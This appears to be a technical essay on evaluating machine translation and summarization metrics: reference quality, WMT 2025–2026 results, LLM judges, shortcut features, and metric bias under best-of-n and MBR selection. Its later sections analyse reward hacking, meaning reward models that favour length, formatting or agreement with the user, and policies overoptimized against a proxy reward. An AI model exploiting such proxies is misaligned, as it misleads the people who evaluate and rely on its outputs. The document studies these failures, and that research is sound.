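Metrics such as chrF and YiSi-1 reward closeness to the reference, which indicates quality only if the reference is good. Suppose the reference for "Non parliamo italiano" wrongly read "We don't speak Spanish." A translation with the same mistake would match all four words, while the correct translation would match only three.

Such cases matter more as systems improve, because more of their translations are better than the reference. In 2025, WMT's raters scored the references along with the systems' outputs, and metrics received no labels distinguishing the two. The reference ranked first without a tie in five language pairs. In English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, it ranked between ninth and thirteenth out of about 20.

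Between the first group of languages and the second, average system-level agreement changed as follows:

| Metric | Change where references were poor |
|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | −0.163 |
| chrF | −0.152 |
| BLEU | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | −0.148 |
| COMET 2022 | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.030 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.199 |

COMET also uses the reference but lost much less than chrF, presumably because it compares the translation with the source as well. The small language models were not given references, so their gains probably have little to do with them. These models likely handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic, two of the languages with good references. The groups therefore differ in more than reference quality, and with only three language pairs in the second group, the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

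TASER gives a cleaner estimate of what a reference contributes, because the same model scored the same translations with and without one. The reference raised TASER's segment-level accuracy from 0.499 to 0.549 and its system-level result from 0.833 to 0.846. So part of chrF's segment-level lead over GPT-4.1 comes from the reference, which GPT-4.1 did not have. By counting the characters shared with a good human translation, chrF uses some of the translator's judgment.

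### References made by machines

WMT stopped commissioning references from scratch for its 2026 test. It said any references would be machine translations that people had edited or an automatic process had selected. Kanojia and colleagues produced the automatically selected references. They used seven models to generate up to 26 candidate translations of each of 3,277 documents, scored the candidates with MetricX-24, and kept the one with the best score for each document.

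An earlier version of the program, which combined the rankings of MetricX and CometKiwi, had chosen text in the wrong language for about 145 documents, usually fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Kanojia and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score of any candidate that a language identifier flagged as being in the wrong language. The penalty grew with the identifier's confidence. After that, the program chose no flagged candidates.

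With the resulting references, chrF ranked systems about as well as it did with human translations. On 1,363 segments that had both, its ranking of 30 systems had a Kendall's tau with the human ranking of 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human ones. But a system gains an advantage when its own translations serve as references. GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of the references, had the highest chrF score, while people ranked it eighth.

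Human ratings of the references also tested how well MetricX compares different kinds of system. TranslateGemma, an open model built for translation, supplied only one candidate per document, while GPT-5.5 usually supplied five. Using MetricX's scores, the program still chose TranslateGemma's translation for 809 documents and one of GPT-5.5's for 764. On the 100-point scale, people rated references from frontier language models within two points of the strongest participating systems, but rated those from specialized open models 14 to 17 points below them, and 24 points below on transcribed speech.

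The documents in the second group weren't harder, since Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 82.5 on one group and 82.8 on the other. MetricX had overrated the specialized models' translations, even though candidates from frontier models were available for the same documents. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some of the models on related metrics, which would also produce this pattern. Their result therefore shows that MetricX misjudges the difference between specialized and frontier models, but not that old training ratings are the reason.

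### The 2026 results

*Hy-MT3* reproduces the organizers' 2026 results for the eight language pairs that WMT26 (2026) asked all participants to prioritize. They range from Czech–German to English–Northern Sámi. The segment-level figures are pairwise difference Pearson and the system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy:

| Metric | Kind | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
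| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET 2022 | fine-tuned | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | string-based | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | string-based | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | fine-tuned | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM judge | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | embedding-based | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi 2022 | fine-tuned | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best LLM judges now led at both levels without using references. On single segments they were far ahead of everything else in the table, though most LLM judges had been at the bottom a year earlier.

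The leading general models rose from 0.489 in 2025 to 0.736 in 2026, but the measure, languages, systems and references all changed, so the rise doesn't show how much the models improved. The 2025 measure counted a judge's tie as wrong whenever people had a preference. The 2026 measure correlates score differences, so a tie counts as a difference of zero and may lower the result only slightly if people gave similar scores. A judge that gives round scores but recognizes large differences should therefore do much better on the 2026 measure.

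The move to contrastive ESA also changed the human ratings, and a change in rating method can miscalibrate a metric even if the translations stay the same. Garland and Berger (2026) planned for this in *Pterodactyl* when they built an LLM judge to detect error-free translations. A cut-off score that worked on the 2025 ratings might be too strict or too lenient for the new ones, so they preferred prompts whose accuracy stayed almost constant when the cut-off moved, even if another prompt had a slightly higher peak accuracy.

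Comparisons within 2026 are safer. COMET and chrF performed almost equally well on segments, but chrF was again better at ranking systems. chrF had to rely on edited or machine-made references, so its system-level result may understate what string-based metrics can do. xCOMET-XXL, which is much larger than COMET, trailed chrF on both segments and systems, although Agrawal and colleagues had found it among the best metrics on good translations from WMT's 2023 test.

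### What LLM judges repaired

In 2025, COMETKiwi and GPT-4.1 were given the same input, a source text and its translation, but GPT-4.1's system-level result was higher by 0.323. In 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash's results were higher than COMETKiwi's by 0.200 at the system level and 0.310 at the segment level. LLM judges have therefore fixed the most serious failure of fine-tuned reference-free metrics, which was that they could hardly rank the newest translation systems.

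These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training ratings, because the LLM judges are also much larger models with broader pre-training. Two entries in the 2025 test come closer because both use Gemma 3. MetricX-25-QE is the 12-billion-parameter version fine-tuned on WMT ratings, and mr7.2.1 uses the 27-billion-parameter version with an automatically optimized prompt. The prompted model scored higher than the fine-tuned one at the system level (0.760 to 0.681) but lower at the segment level (0.467 to 0.524). Without the metric-tuned systems, the system-level gap almost disappeared (0.761 to 0.747).

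Narrow ratings look less harmful in this comparison than in the one between COMETKiwi and GPT-4.1. A capable language model fine-tuned on WMT's ratings still ranked ordinary new systems about as well as a larger, prompted related model. It also seems to have learned finer distinctions between single translations from the ratings, although the prompted model may have lost accuracy through ties. It did not learn from them how to handle outputs from systems tuned to score well, which need a separate explanation.

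Other entries suggest that fine-tuning can do more harm than this. GEMBA-v2, a prompt for GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.811 for systems and 0.533 for segments. EnsembleSlick, which combines a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini with other fine-tuned models, scored 0.600 and 0.478. The base models and training data differ, so fine-tuning may not have caused the lower scores.

Prompting a language model does not by itself guarantee good results. In 2025, Mistral 7B scored 0.527 at the system level, about the same as COMETKiwi. In 2026, gemba-poly trailed chrF at both levels, although it runs on a model with 70 billion parameters. But good results are not confined to the largest commercial models. The organizers' 2026 report, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

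LLM judges may also bring a new bias. Kanojia and colleagues cite evidence that language models prefer their own outputs to equally good ones from other models. This matters more now that the same model families both write and judge translations. The high averages for 2026 show that rankings were accurate overall despite any such preference, but an average over many systems could hide an advantage for one or two of them.

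## Scores that rest on features that merely accompany quality

A language model that prefers its own outputs makes the same mistake whenever it judges them, so having it judge more outputs doesn't help. Many other features of a text can cause this kind of error. For instance, long answers tend to be informative, and summaries that copy from an article tend to be true to it. If such a feature accompanies quality in the training data, a metric can learn to use it as a shortcut, scoring the feature instead of quality.

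Random errors are less of a problem when comparing systems, because they average out. Suppose system A's outputs are half a point better than system B's on average, and a metric's score for each output has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Over 400 outputs the error in each system's average is only about 0.05, so the metric almost always ranks A first. Now suppose the metric has no random error but adds a point for each extra hundred words, and B's outputs are a hundred words longer. The metric then puts B ahead by half a point, however many outputs are scored.

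### The same metric on different data

Let a metric's score be m = q + f, where q is quality and f is the feature. Both have a variance of 1, and r is the correlation between them. The covariance of score and quality is then 1 + r and the variance of the score is 2 + 2r, so

corr(m, q) = (1 + r) / √(2 + 2r) = √[(1 + r)/2]

The last column gives the same correlation for a metric that counts the feature twice, m = q + 2f:

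| r | Score is q + f | Score is q + 2f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Only the data changes from row to row; the two metrics stay the same. Where quality and the feature are correlated, a metric that gives the feature twice the weight of quality still reaches 0.91, and a test on such data would hardly distinguish it from the other metric.

A shortcut, unlike a narrow range of quality, can make correlations negative. The second metric's correlation with quality falls below 0 once r is below −0.5, and the metric then tends to score worse outputs higher.

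### Ranking translations without reading the source

One way to measure how much a test rewards shortcuts is to enter a metric that lacks essential information. The source-only and translation-only models in WMT's 2025 test served this purpose. Perrella and colleagues proposed such models in 2024 and called them sentinel metrics.

The source-only model gave every system the same average score because they all translated the same texts. It therefore couldn't rank them, and its soft pairwise accuracy was only 0.509. The translation-only model did little better at 0.572, but its accuracy rose to 0.684 when Lavie and colleagues left out the metric-tuned systems, the largest gain of any metric. MetricX-25-QE, which also sees the source, scored 0.747 on the remaining systems. If 0.5 is chance, the translation-only model was about three quarters as far above chance as MetricX-25-QE.

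The test gives little evidence that MetricX compares translations with their sources. Systems that write fluently usually also translate accurately, so a metric that measures only fluency gets most of the ranking right. MetricX may still use the source, since two metrics can reach similar rankings in different ways.

At the segment level, the source text alone can help predict translation quality, because difficult sentences tend to get worse translations. Comparing only translations of the same source removes this clue. Agrawal and colleagues found that the correlations of ordinary metrics also drop under this comparison, so source difficulty had contributed to those correlations.

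Comparing only translations of the same source does little to remove the effect of fluency. According to DiIanni and Deutsch, the translation-only model's correlation on WMT's 2024 English–German data was 0.306 over all translations and 0.298 between translations of the same source. Its segment-level accuracy with ties was 0.517, which placed it sixth, ahead of COMET at 0.482.

How well a judge of fluency does depends on which systems are in the test. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, split each system's MQM score into a part for adequacy, a, which covers errors of meaning, and a part for fluency, f. They describe a set of systems by the balance

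β = var(a) / (var(a) + var(f))

If fluency and accuracy are unrelated, a metric that measured fluency perfectly and ignored meaning would have a correlation of √(1 − β) with the total, which is 0.89 when β is 0.2 but 0.45 when β is 0.8. Because β differs substantially between WMT's datasets, the same metric can look strong in one year and weak in another. Shayegh and Kazemi propose choosing β deliberately and weighting the systems to match it, keeping the weights as equal as possible. Someone picking a metric for medical leaflets could then ask which one is best when systems differ mainly in accuracy.

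### Copying as a sign of faithfulness

The clearest case of a shortcut comes from summarization. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, studied metrics that check whether a summary is faithful to its article. A summary made of copied sentences is usually faithful, but so is a good paraphrase. They measured copying by density, roughly the average length of the passages a summary copies from the article.

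Two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, correlated at 0.36 and 0.38 with human ratings of faithfulness, but at 0.59 and 0.76 with density. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC did.

Noise in the human ratings can't explain all of these numbers. It can make even an accurate metric correlate more strongly with density, which isn't noisy, than with the ratings. But if FactCC measured faithfulness exactly, and the raters' errors were unrelated to copying, density would correlate with the ratings only through faithfulness, at 0.59 × 0.36 = 0.21. The actual correlation between density and the ratings was above 0.36.

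Durmus and colleagues then compared whole systems, using the ratings in SummEval. They looked separately at systems that were faithful (above 4.5 out of 5) but copied little, as the best systems of the time did. The figures are the share of pairs of systems that each measure ordered as people did:

| Measure | All systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
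| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC with a newer encoder | 78% | 28% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Across all systems, density did as well as either trained metric. In the smaller group, all three did worse than guessing. The systems in that group are close in quality, but that should lower accuracy only to about 50%. Density seems to rank these systems partly backwards, and the trained metrics erred along with it. The group is small, though, so some of the shortfall may be chance.

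The last two rows are better evidence, because the two metrics differ only in how Durmus and colleagues trained them. Both start from the same pre-trained encoder and learn from the same artificial examples, made by altering sentences from articles. The second metric has an extra part that tries to predict density from the encoder's output. Training improves that part as usual, but it changes the encoder in the opposite direction, so that density becomes harder to predict. In effect, the encoder minimizes

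loss for faithfulness − λ × loss for density

with λ rising from 0 to 1 during training. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28, and its accuracy on the difficult group rose from 28% to 59%. Its accuracy on all systems improved as well, so density had been hurting the metric even where it looked useful. But 59% is still a weak result, and Durmus and colleagues already knew which shortcut to remove.

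### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can also write test examples in which a feature no longer accompanies quality. WMT collects such challenge sets from outside teams, and two from 2025 target shortcuts.

CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. It uses a language model to vary how long the irrelevant text is and how far it strays from the topic. COMETKiwi, MetricX and Remedy often gave these translations high scores. In ordinary data, a translation that starts well rarely changes the subject halfway through, so a metric can do well there even if its scores depend less on the end of a translation than on the beginning.

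GAMBIT+ tests for gender bias with sentences that mention an occupation but not the person's gender. Each sentence has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise the same. The two are equally correct, so any consistent difference in score comes from gender alone. The set covers 33 language pairs, with more than 8,500 source texts in each.

All the metrics tested scored the masculine and feminine versions differently. Most rated masculine translations better overall, but often rated feminine ones better for nurses, midwives and cleaners. The average gap was over 100% for UvA-MT, about 70% for rankedCOMET and under 4% for several others. These percentages exaggerate the contrast between metrics, because rankedCOMET replaces COMET's scores with values based on their rank, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one. UvA-MT relies on a language model's probabilities and uses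 no human ratings, so its bias must come from the model's training text. Better ratings alone would therefore not prevent such shortcuts.

COMET's high scores for Russian output in place of Ukrainian probably come from a shortcut too, since translations with the right meaning in its training data were almost always in the right language. A shortcut doesn't explain its scores for empty output, because an empty line has no misleading feature. COMET probably saw too few empty lines in training to learn that they are worthless. *MSLC24* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2024) had already warned of inconsistent scores for empty and wrong-language text, and some metrics still gave unexpected scores to empty text a year later.

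### From dialogue metrics to reward models

Durmus and colleagues also tested metrics for replies in a conversation, which are closer to the answers that reward models score. One of them, DialogRPT, is nearly a reward model itself: a version of GPT-2 trained to predict the upvotes and replies that comments receive on Reddit. Another, USL-H, combines scores for several aspects of a reply. These are their correlations on three sets of conversations:

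| Conversations | Metric | With human ratings | With length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | DialogRPT | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| PersonaChat | USL-H | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| TopicalChat | DialogRPT | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| TopicalChat | USL-H | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| DailyDialog | DialogRPT | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| DailyDialog | USL-H | 0.09 | −0.21 |

On TopicalChat, a simple combination of a reply's length and perplexity agreed with human judgments significantly better than any of the trained metrics, even though it was computed without what the other speaker said.

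DialogRPT correlates more with length than with human ratings in all three sets, so it may well reward length. The evidence that USL-H does so is weaker, because its correlation with length is negative on DailyDialog. It more likely scores something that correlates with length in two of the sets and with brevity in the third.

Learning such features can lower a reward model's training loss. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 60% of the training pairs. A model that scores all answers equally has an average Bradley–Terry loss of 0.693. A model that uses only length, and always scores the longer answer 0.41 points higher, has a loss of 0.673, so length reduces the loss even when the model has learned nothing about content. The length-only model would also be right on 60% of held-out pairs from the same source.

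Formatting can work the same way if careful answers in the training data more often have headings and lists. Agreement with the user can too. Suppose users state a belief in their questions and are right 80% of the time. When one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, a reward model that always prefers agreement picks the correct answer 80% of the time. On harder questions, where users are right only 30% of the time, its accuracy falls to 30%.

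### Removing a feature, and how much of it to remove

An obvious correction is to estimate how the score rises with length and subtract that amount. It tends to subtract too much. In the first example, with r = 0.8, the score rises by 1.8 points for each point of the feature. Only 1 of those points is bias, and the other 0.8 is there because better outputs have more of the feature. Subtracting all 1.8 leaves q − 0.8f, which has these correlations with quality:

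| r | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The correction helps on unfamiliar data but badly hurts performance on familiar data, so a developer who tested it only on held-out pairs from the original source would reject it.

Subtracting exactly 1 would recover quality perfectly. That number can be found from pairs like those in GAMBIT+, which change the feature while holding quality fixed, but not from ordinary data. For a reward model, an equivalent pair is the same answer with and without headings, or with and without padding.

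Another option is to balance the training pairs. If the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 pairs, discarding 200 of those 600 leaves 400 wins for the longer answer and 400 for the shorter, so favoring length alone no longer lowers the loss. This discards a fifth of the data to correct for one feature, and the reward model can still learn to favor headings.

All of these methods assume that the feature has no value of its own, which people may reasonably dispute. A longer answer can be better because it explains more, and headings make a long answer easier to use. If the feature does have value, a reward model should give it some credit, and the error is only the difference between that credit and what people would give. Suppose people choose the version with headings 60% of the time when the content is identical. Under the Bradley–Terry model, headings are then worth 0.41 points. If the reward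 model adds 1.39 points, as if people chose headings 80% of the time, the excess is 0.98. Removing all 1.39 points would make the scores of answers with headings 0.41 points too low.

This defence is strongest for formatting and weakest for agreement with the user. Someone who asks whether a mistaken belief is true may like being told yes, but presumably wanted the correct answer.

People's choices also depend on what the task lets them express. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, had translators score English–Korean documents that either came from one system or mixed passages from several. The average scores were almost the same, 86.1 for the coherent documents and 86.9 for the mixed ones. But when three raters saw both versions side by side and had to pick the one by a single translator, they were right 87% of the time. People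 can notice incoherence, yet their scores for individual passages did not reflect it. Similarly, a quick choice between two answers may reflect a liking for headings more reliably than a factual error that takes ten minutes to check.

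## Outputs selected or trained to score well on the metric

Outputs chosen for their high metric scores are out of domain because the metric was used to choose them. If a developer generates many translations and keeps the ones with the highest scores, some will be good and others merely overrated, while the underrated ones are discarded. The remaining scores are therefore too high on average, even if the metric has no bias on ordinary text. With text that is out of domain because of its source, such as medical text or translations into Wolof, the scores may be too high or too low.

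### How selection collects errors

Let a metric's score again be m = q + e, with quality and error independent and normally distributed. If m is measured from the average, the expected error of an output with that score is

E(e | m) = m × var(e) / (var(q) + var(e))

When quality and error both have a variance of 1, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average is error. The best-scoring of 16 candidates scores 2.5 points above average but is only 1.25 points better. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.5 instead, that candidate scores 2.0 points above average, but the real gain is the 0.4 points calculated earlier.

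In this model more candidates always help, though less than the score suggests. For quality to fall, the metric has to make rare but very large errors. Suppose it scores ordinary outputs perfectly, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but one output in 1,000 is worthless (a true quality of −10) and gets a score of 5. On average, the selected output then looks like this:

| Candidates | Score | True quality |
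|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −5.1 |

This metric ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the flaw. But a set of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the worthless outputs.

### Choosing translations with a metric

A translation system normally uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, or beam search, which keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones. Both rely only on the system's own probabilities. Reranking by quality estimation instead samples many complete translations, scores each with a reference-free metric and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n selection with the metric as the reward model.

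Minimum Bayes risk decoding makes it possible to use a metric that needs a reference. No reference exists while the system is translating, so the candidates serve as references for one another. For a source x and candidates h₁ to hₙ, the system picks the candidate h with the highest value of

(1/n) × Σ u(x, h, hⱼ)

where u is the metric and the sum runs over all the candidates. With 128 candidates this takes 128² = 16,384 comparisons, compared with 128 scores for reranking. The method should filter out isolated mistakes. If 90 of 100 candidates give the year 1970, one that gives 1980 disagrees with most of the others and should lose.

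That works only if the metric penalizes a wrong year. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used the method to find out what COMET overlooks. They translated between German and English, sampling 100 translations per sentence. For a sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, selecting with chrF++ gave a translation with the right year, while selecting with COMET gave one with 1980. The share of numbers that were genuinely wrong was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with a version of COMET trained on direct assessment, and 16.6% with one trained on MQM.

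They then altered one detail of a good translation at a time and recorded how far its average COMET score fell. In English translations, changing one digit of a number lowered the score by 0.024, while changing one letter of an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270. A wrong year therefore lowers the score less than a tenth as much as a typing error does, and slightly smoother wording elsewhere in the sentence can make up for it. Both penalties were larger when the comparison used human references instead of sampled candidates, but their ratio was about the same, so the quality of the candidates was not the main cause of the difference.

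Retraining helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations to COMET's 640,000 training examples, with numbers or names altered and scores lowered. The retrained metric selected translations that matched numbers and names better than before, but in six of eight comparisons they still did worse than those selected by BLEU or chrF++. Perhaps the encoder gives different numbers such similar vectors that fine-tuning can't easily separate them. Hämmerl and colleagues later had more success with artificial pairs, but they tested the metric on prepared pairs of translations. That is an easier test than using it to select from 100 candidates.

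### What people think of the selected translations

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports human ratings of translations selected this way. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 candidate translations of each source text, and the researchers selected among them with many different metrics. The professional-style MQM ratings covered translations of 400 source texts in each of six language pairs, and the same rater scored every version of a given text.

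Every metric gave its highest average score to translations it had helped select, and related metrics also scored those translations highly. Selecting with MetricX instead of using greedy decoding cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66 and raised the xCOMET-XXL score from 82.3 to 85.5, but lowered chrF from 57.2 to 50.3. The human raters generally found that translations selected with a single metric were no better than those from greedy decoding. They rated some significantly worse, including those selected with MetricX for Chinese–English.

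In one Chinese text, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave a slightly clumsy but accurate translation. Selecting with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL gave a smoother version in which the item isn't in stock yet. The rater deducted 10 points for the false statement, but MetricX gave this version a better (lower) error score than the accurate one, 0.26 versus 0.66.

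Unfamiliar subject matter does not seem to explain the poor results of selecting translations with a metric. For English–German, selection with MetricX gave worse average ratings than greedy decoding on news, the field best represented in metrics' training data, but slightly better ratings on speech. Kovacs and colleagues found no clear pattern by field, although each field had few texts.

Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency, which newer systems achieve without such selection. This agrees with the formula above, in which metric error accounts for more of the difference in scores as the candidates become more alike in quality.

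Combining metrics gave better results. An ensemble ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and kept the one with the best average rank. Raters judged the strongest ensemble, which included both learned and string-based metrics, significantly better than greedy decoding. In the seller example, CometKiwi and COMET had both scored the false translation below the greedy one, so the average rank ruled it out. An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. Only one rater judged each translation, so these results depend somewhat on individual judgment.

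Selecting outputs by their agreement with other candidates can also fail. For WMT's 2026 references, Kanojia and colleagues tried a variant of minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which COMET compared the three top-ranked candidates with one another. This reduced the number of documents in the wrong language from 145 to 74, excluding Indonesian, which the language identifier confused with Malay. Many remained because COMET scores two Russian candidates highly against each other even when the target language is Kazakh. Small scoring errors were enough to select the wrong language. Removing the language penalty from the final program improved its average MetricX score by only about 0.05 points, but brought back 162 documents flagged as being in the wrong language.

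### Checking with another metric

Researchers who select outputs with one metric often evaluate them with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, show why this offers little protection. They use the term "metric interference" for the problem of using the same metric, or a related one, both to influence a system and to evaluate it. The following scores are for English–Chinese translations by Tower-v2-7B, selected from 20 candidates. For MetricX, lower is better.

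| Selected with | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.5 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 81.2 | 1.42 |

COMET, CometKiwi and MetricX learn from similar human ratings, so they tend to overrate the same translations. A developer who selected translations with COMET and checked them with the other two would see higher scores on both. At WMT in 2024, a Tower system that used COMET to select translations came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in all 11 in the human evaluation.

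The distortion is concentrated in a minority of translations. When Pombal and colleagues compared translations selected using COMET with greedy ones, COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for about 63% of texts. For about a third, COMET rose and chrF fell.

Using a metric to choose training data has a milder effect. The metric filters examples written by others and the model then writes its own translations, so errors in the scores affect the output less directly. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million. Choosing the pairs with CometKiwi instead of at random raised the model's CometKiwi score from 67.8 to 73.0, but it also raised chrF from 24.4 to 26.6, so much of the gain is probably real.

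LLM judges have the same weakness as fine-tuned metrics. Selecting Chinese–English translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. WMT's organizers included an LLM judge in their 2025 automatic ranking partly to reduce the advantage of reranked systems, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* reports that some participants had already used that judge as a reward model.

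A fall in chrF doesn't prove that quality fell, because string-based metrics may underrate unusual but correct wording. Pombal and colleagues used WMT's 2024 ratings to compare the COMET-selected Tower system with strong general language models. Soft pairwise accuracy on these comparisons was 0.456 for chrF, 0.652 for MetricX and 0.678 for COMET. Switching from COMET to either of the other metrics would have lowered accuracy, even though COMET had selected the translations.

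Their correction, MintAdjust, learns from ordinary translations to predict the COMET score from the scores of several other metrics. It then replaces the COMET scores of the selected translations with its predictions, which removes some of the excess. Its accuracy on the same comparisons was 0.685, only slightly above COMET's own. MintAdjust cannot remove an error that all the other metrics share.

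### WMT's 2025 results without tuned systems

Some of the translation systems in WMT's 2025 test had been tuned with automatic metrics, and others had not. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general language models and public translation services, chrF's lead over COMET in soft pairwise accuracy shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. The lead shrank because COMET's accuracy rose while chrF's barely changed.

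Averages over all systems can understate the effect on the tuned ones. If 6 of 20 systems were tuned, 99 of the 190 pairs would contain at least one tuned system. COMET's averages of 0.709 over all pairs and 0.770 over pairs without tuned systems would then imply an average of about 0.65 on those 99, compared with about 0.79 for chrF.

Tuning did not necessarily cause four fifths of COMET's deficit, because leaving out systems changes more than the amount of tuning. The excluded systems were probably smaller and more specialized than the rest, and removing them also changes the range of quality and the kinds of errors in the test. A metric could do better on the remaining systems simply because they are easier to tell apart.

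Other metrics' results suggest that the change of systems mattered. Accuracy fell from 0.568 to 0.478 for the small LLM judge Command R7B, and from 0.466 to 0.374 for UvA-MT. There is no obvious reason why removing systems that game COMET would make these judges worse. The translation-only model gained more than COMET did, although developers have little reason to tune a system on it. Its gain could still be an effect of tuning, if tuned systems write unusually fluent text that any judge of fluency overrates, but it could equally come from the different mix of systems.

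A better comparison would keep the underlying model the same. The automatic scores for 2025 include Command A and CommandA-WMT, presumably a version adapted for the task. In English–Czech, three fine-tuned metrics and both LLM judges scored the adapted version higher. In English–Egyptian Arabic, the fine-tuned metrics and the judge that runs on Command A did so again, but the GPT-4.1 judge gave the adapted version 75.4, compared with 80.0 for Command A. Without human ratings of both versions on the same texts, we can't tell which judge was right. The study by Kovacs and colleagues has such ratings and is stronger evidence than the WMT comparison that selection makes metric scores misleading.

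### A reward model for summaries

A translation metric can work as a reward model on fixed pairs of outputs. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi on the difficult translation pairs in a multilingual reward-model benchmark. With only 550 million parameters, it did about as well as the two best reward models on German and better on Chinese. But accuracy on fixed pairs is weak evidence of how well a metric will work when a system is optimized against its score.

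Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) studied both in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They collected people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximize

r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives summary y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability before this training. The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it.

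With moderate optimization, the method worked well. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model also matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time on summaries of news articles, which it had never been trained to score. The raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the model had almost no room to improve on this test. The policy trained on Reddit posts also wrote good news summaries without training on news. These results are better than COMET's on biomedical text, though the change from Reddit to news may be smaller.

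ROUGE agreed with people on about 57% of pairs of summaries written by the imitation models, but on only about 50% of pairs written by policies trained on human feedback, no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with people on 62% of the pairs from those policies. ROUGE's agreement may have dropped partly because these summaries were closer in quality, as in the earlier tests of good translations.

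To test the effect of stronger optimization, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with different values of β against an earlier version of the reward model. As the policies moved further from the starting model, people's preference for their summaries first rose and then fell, while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. The reward model's success on news did not reveal this problem, because those summaries did not come from a policy that had been optimized so strongly.

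When the researchers used ROUGE to choose the best of many candidates, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE has no trained parameters, so overoptimization does not require a learned metric.

### Overoptimization curves

Measuring such a curve with human ratings is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those choices. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

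They measured how far optimization had moved the policy with the KL divergence, the average of ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the answers that the new policy gives. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward closely followed

best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficient a describes how much the true reward rises at first, and b describes how quickly the gains decline. R is measured relative to the starting policy's reward.

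For a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve is R = d − 0.1d², which peaks at R = 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. At the peak, the KL divergence, d², is 25. Since the divergence for best-of-n is approximately ln n − (n − 1)/n, reaching the peak would take about 200 billion candidates. With 16 candidates, d is only 1.35 and R is 1.17, so nobody would see a decline from best-of-n selection with these coefficients.

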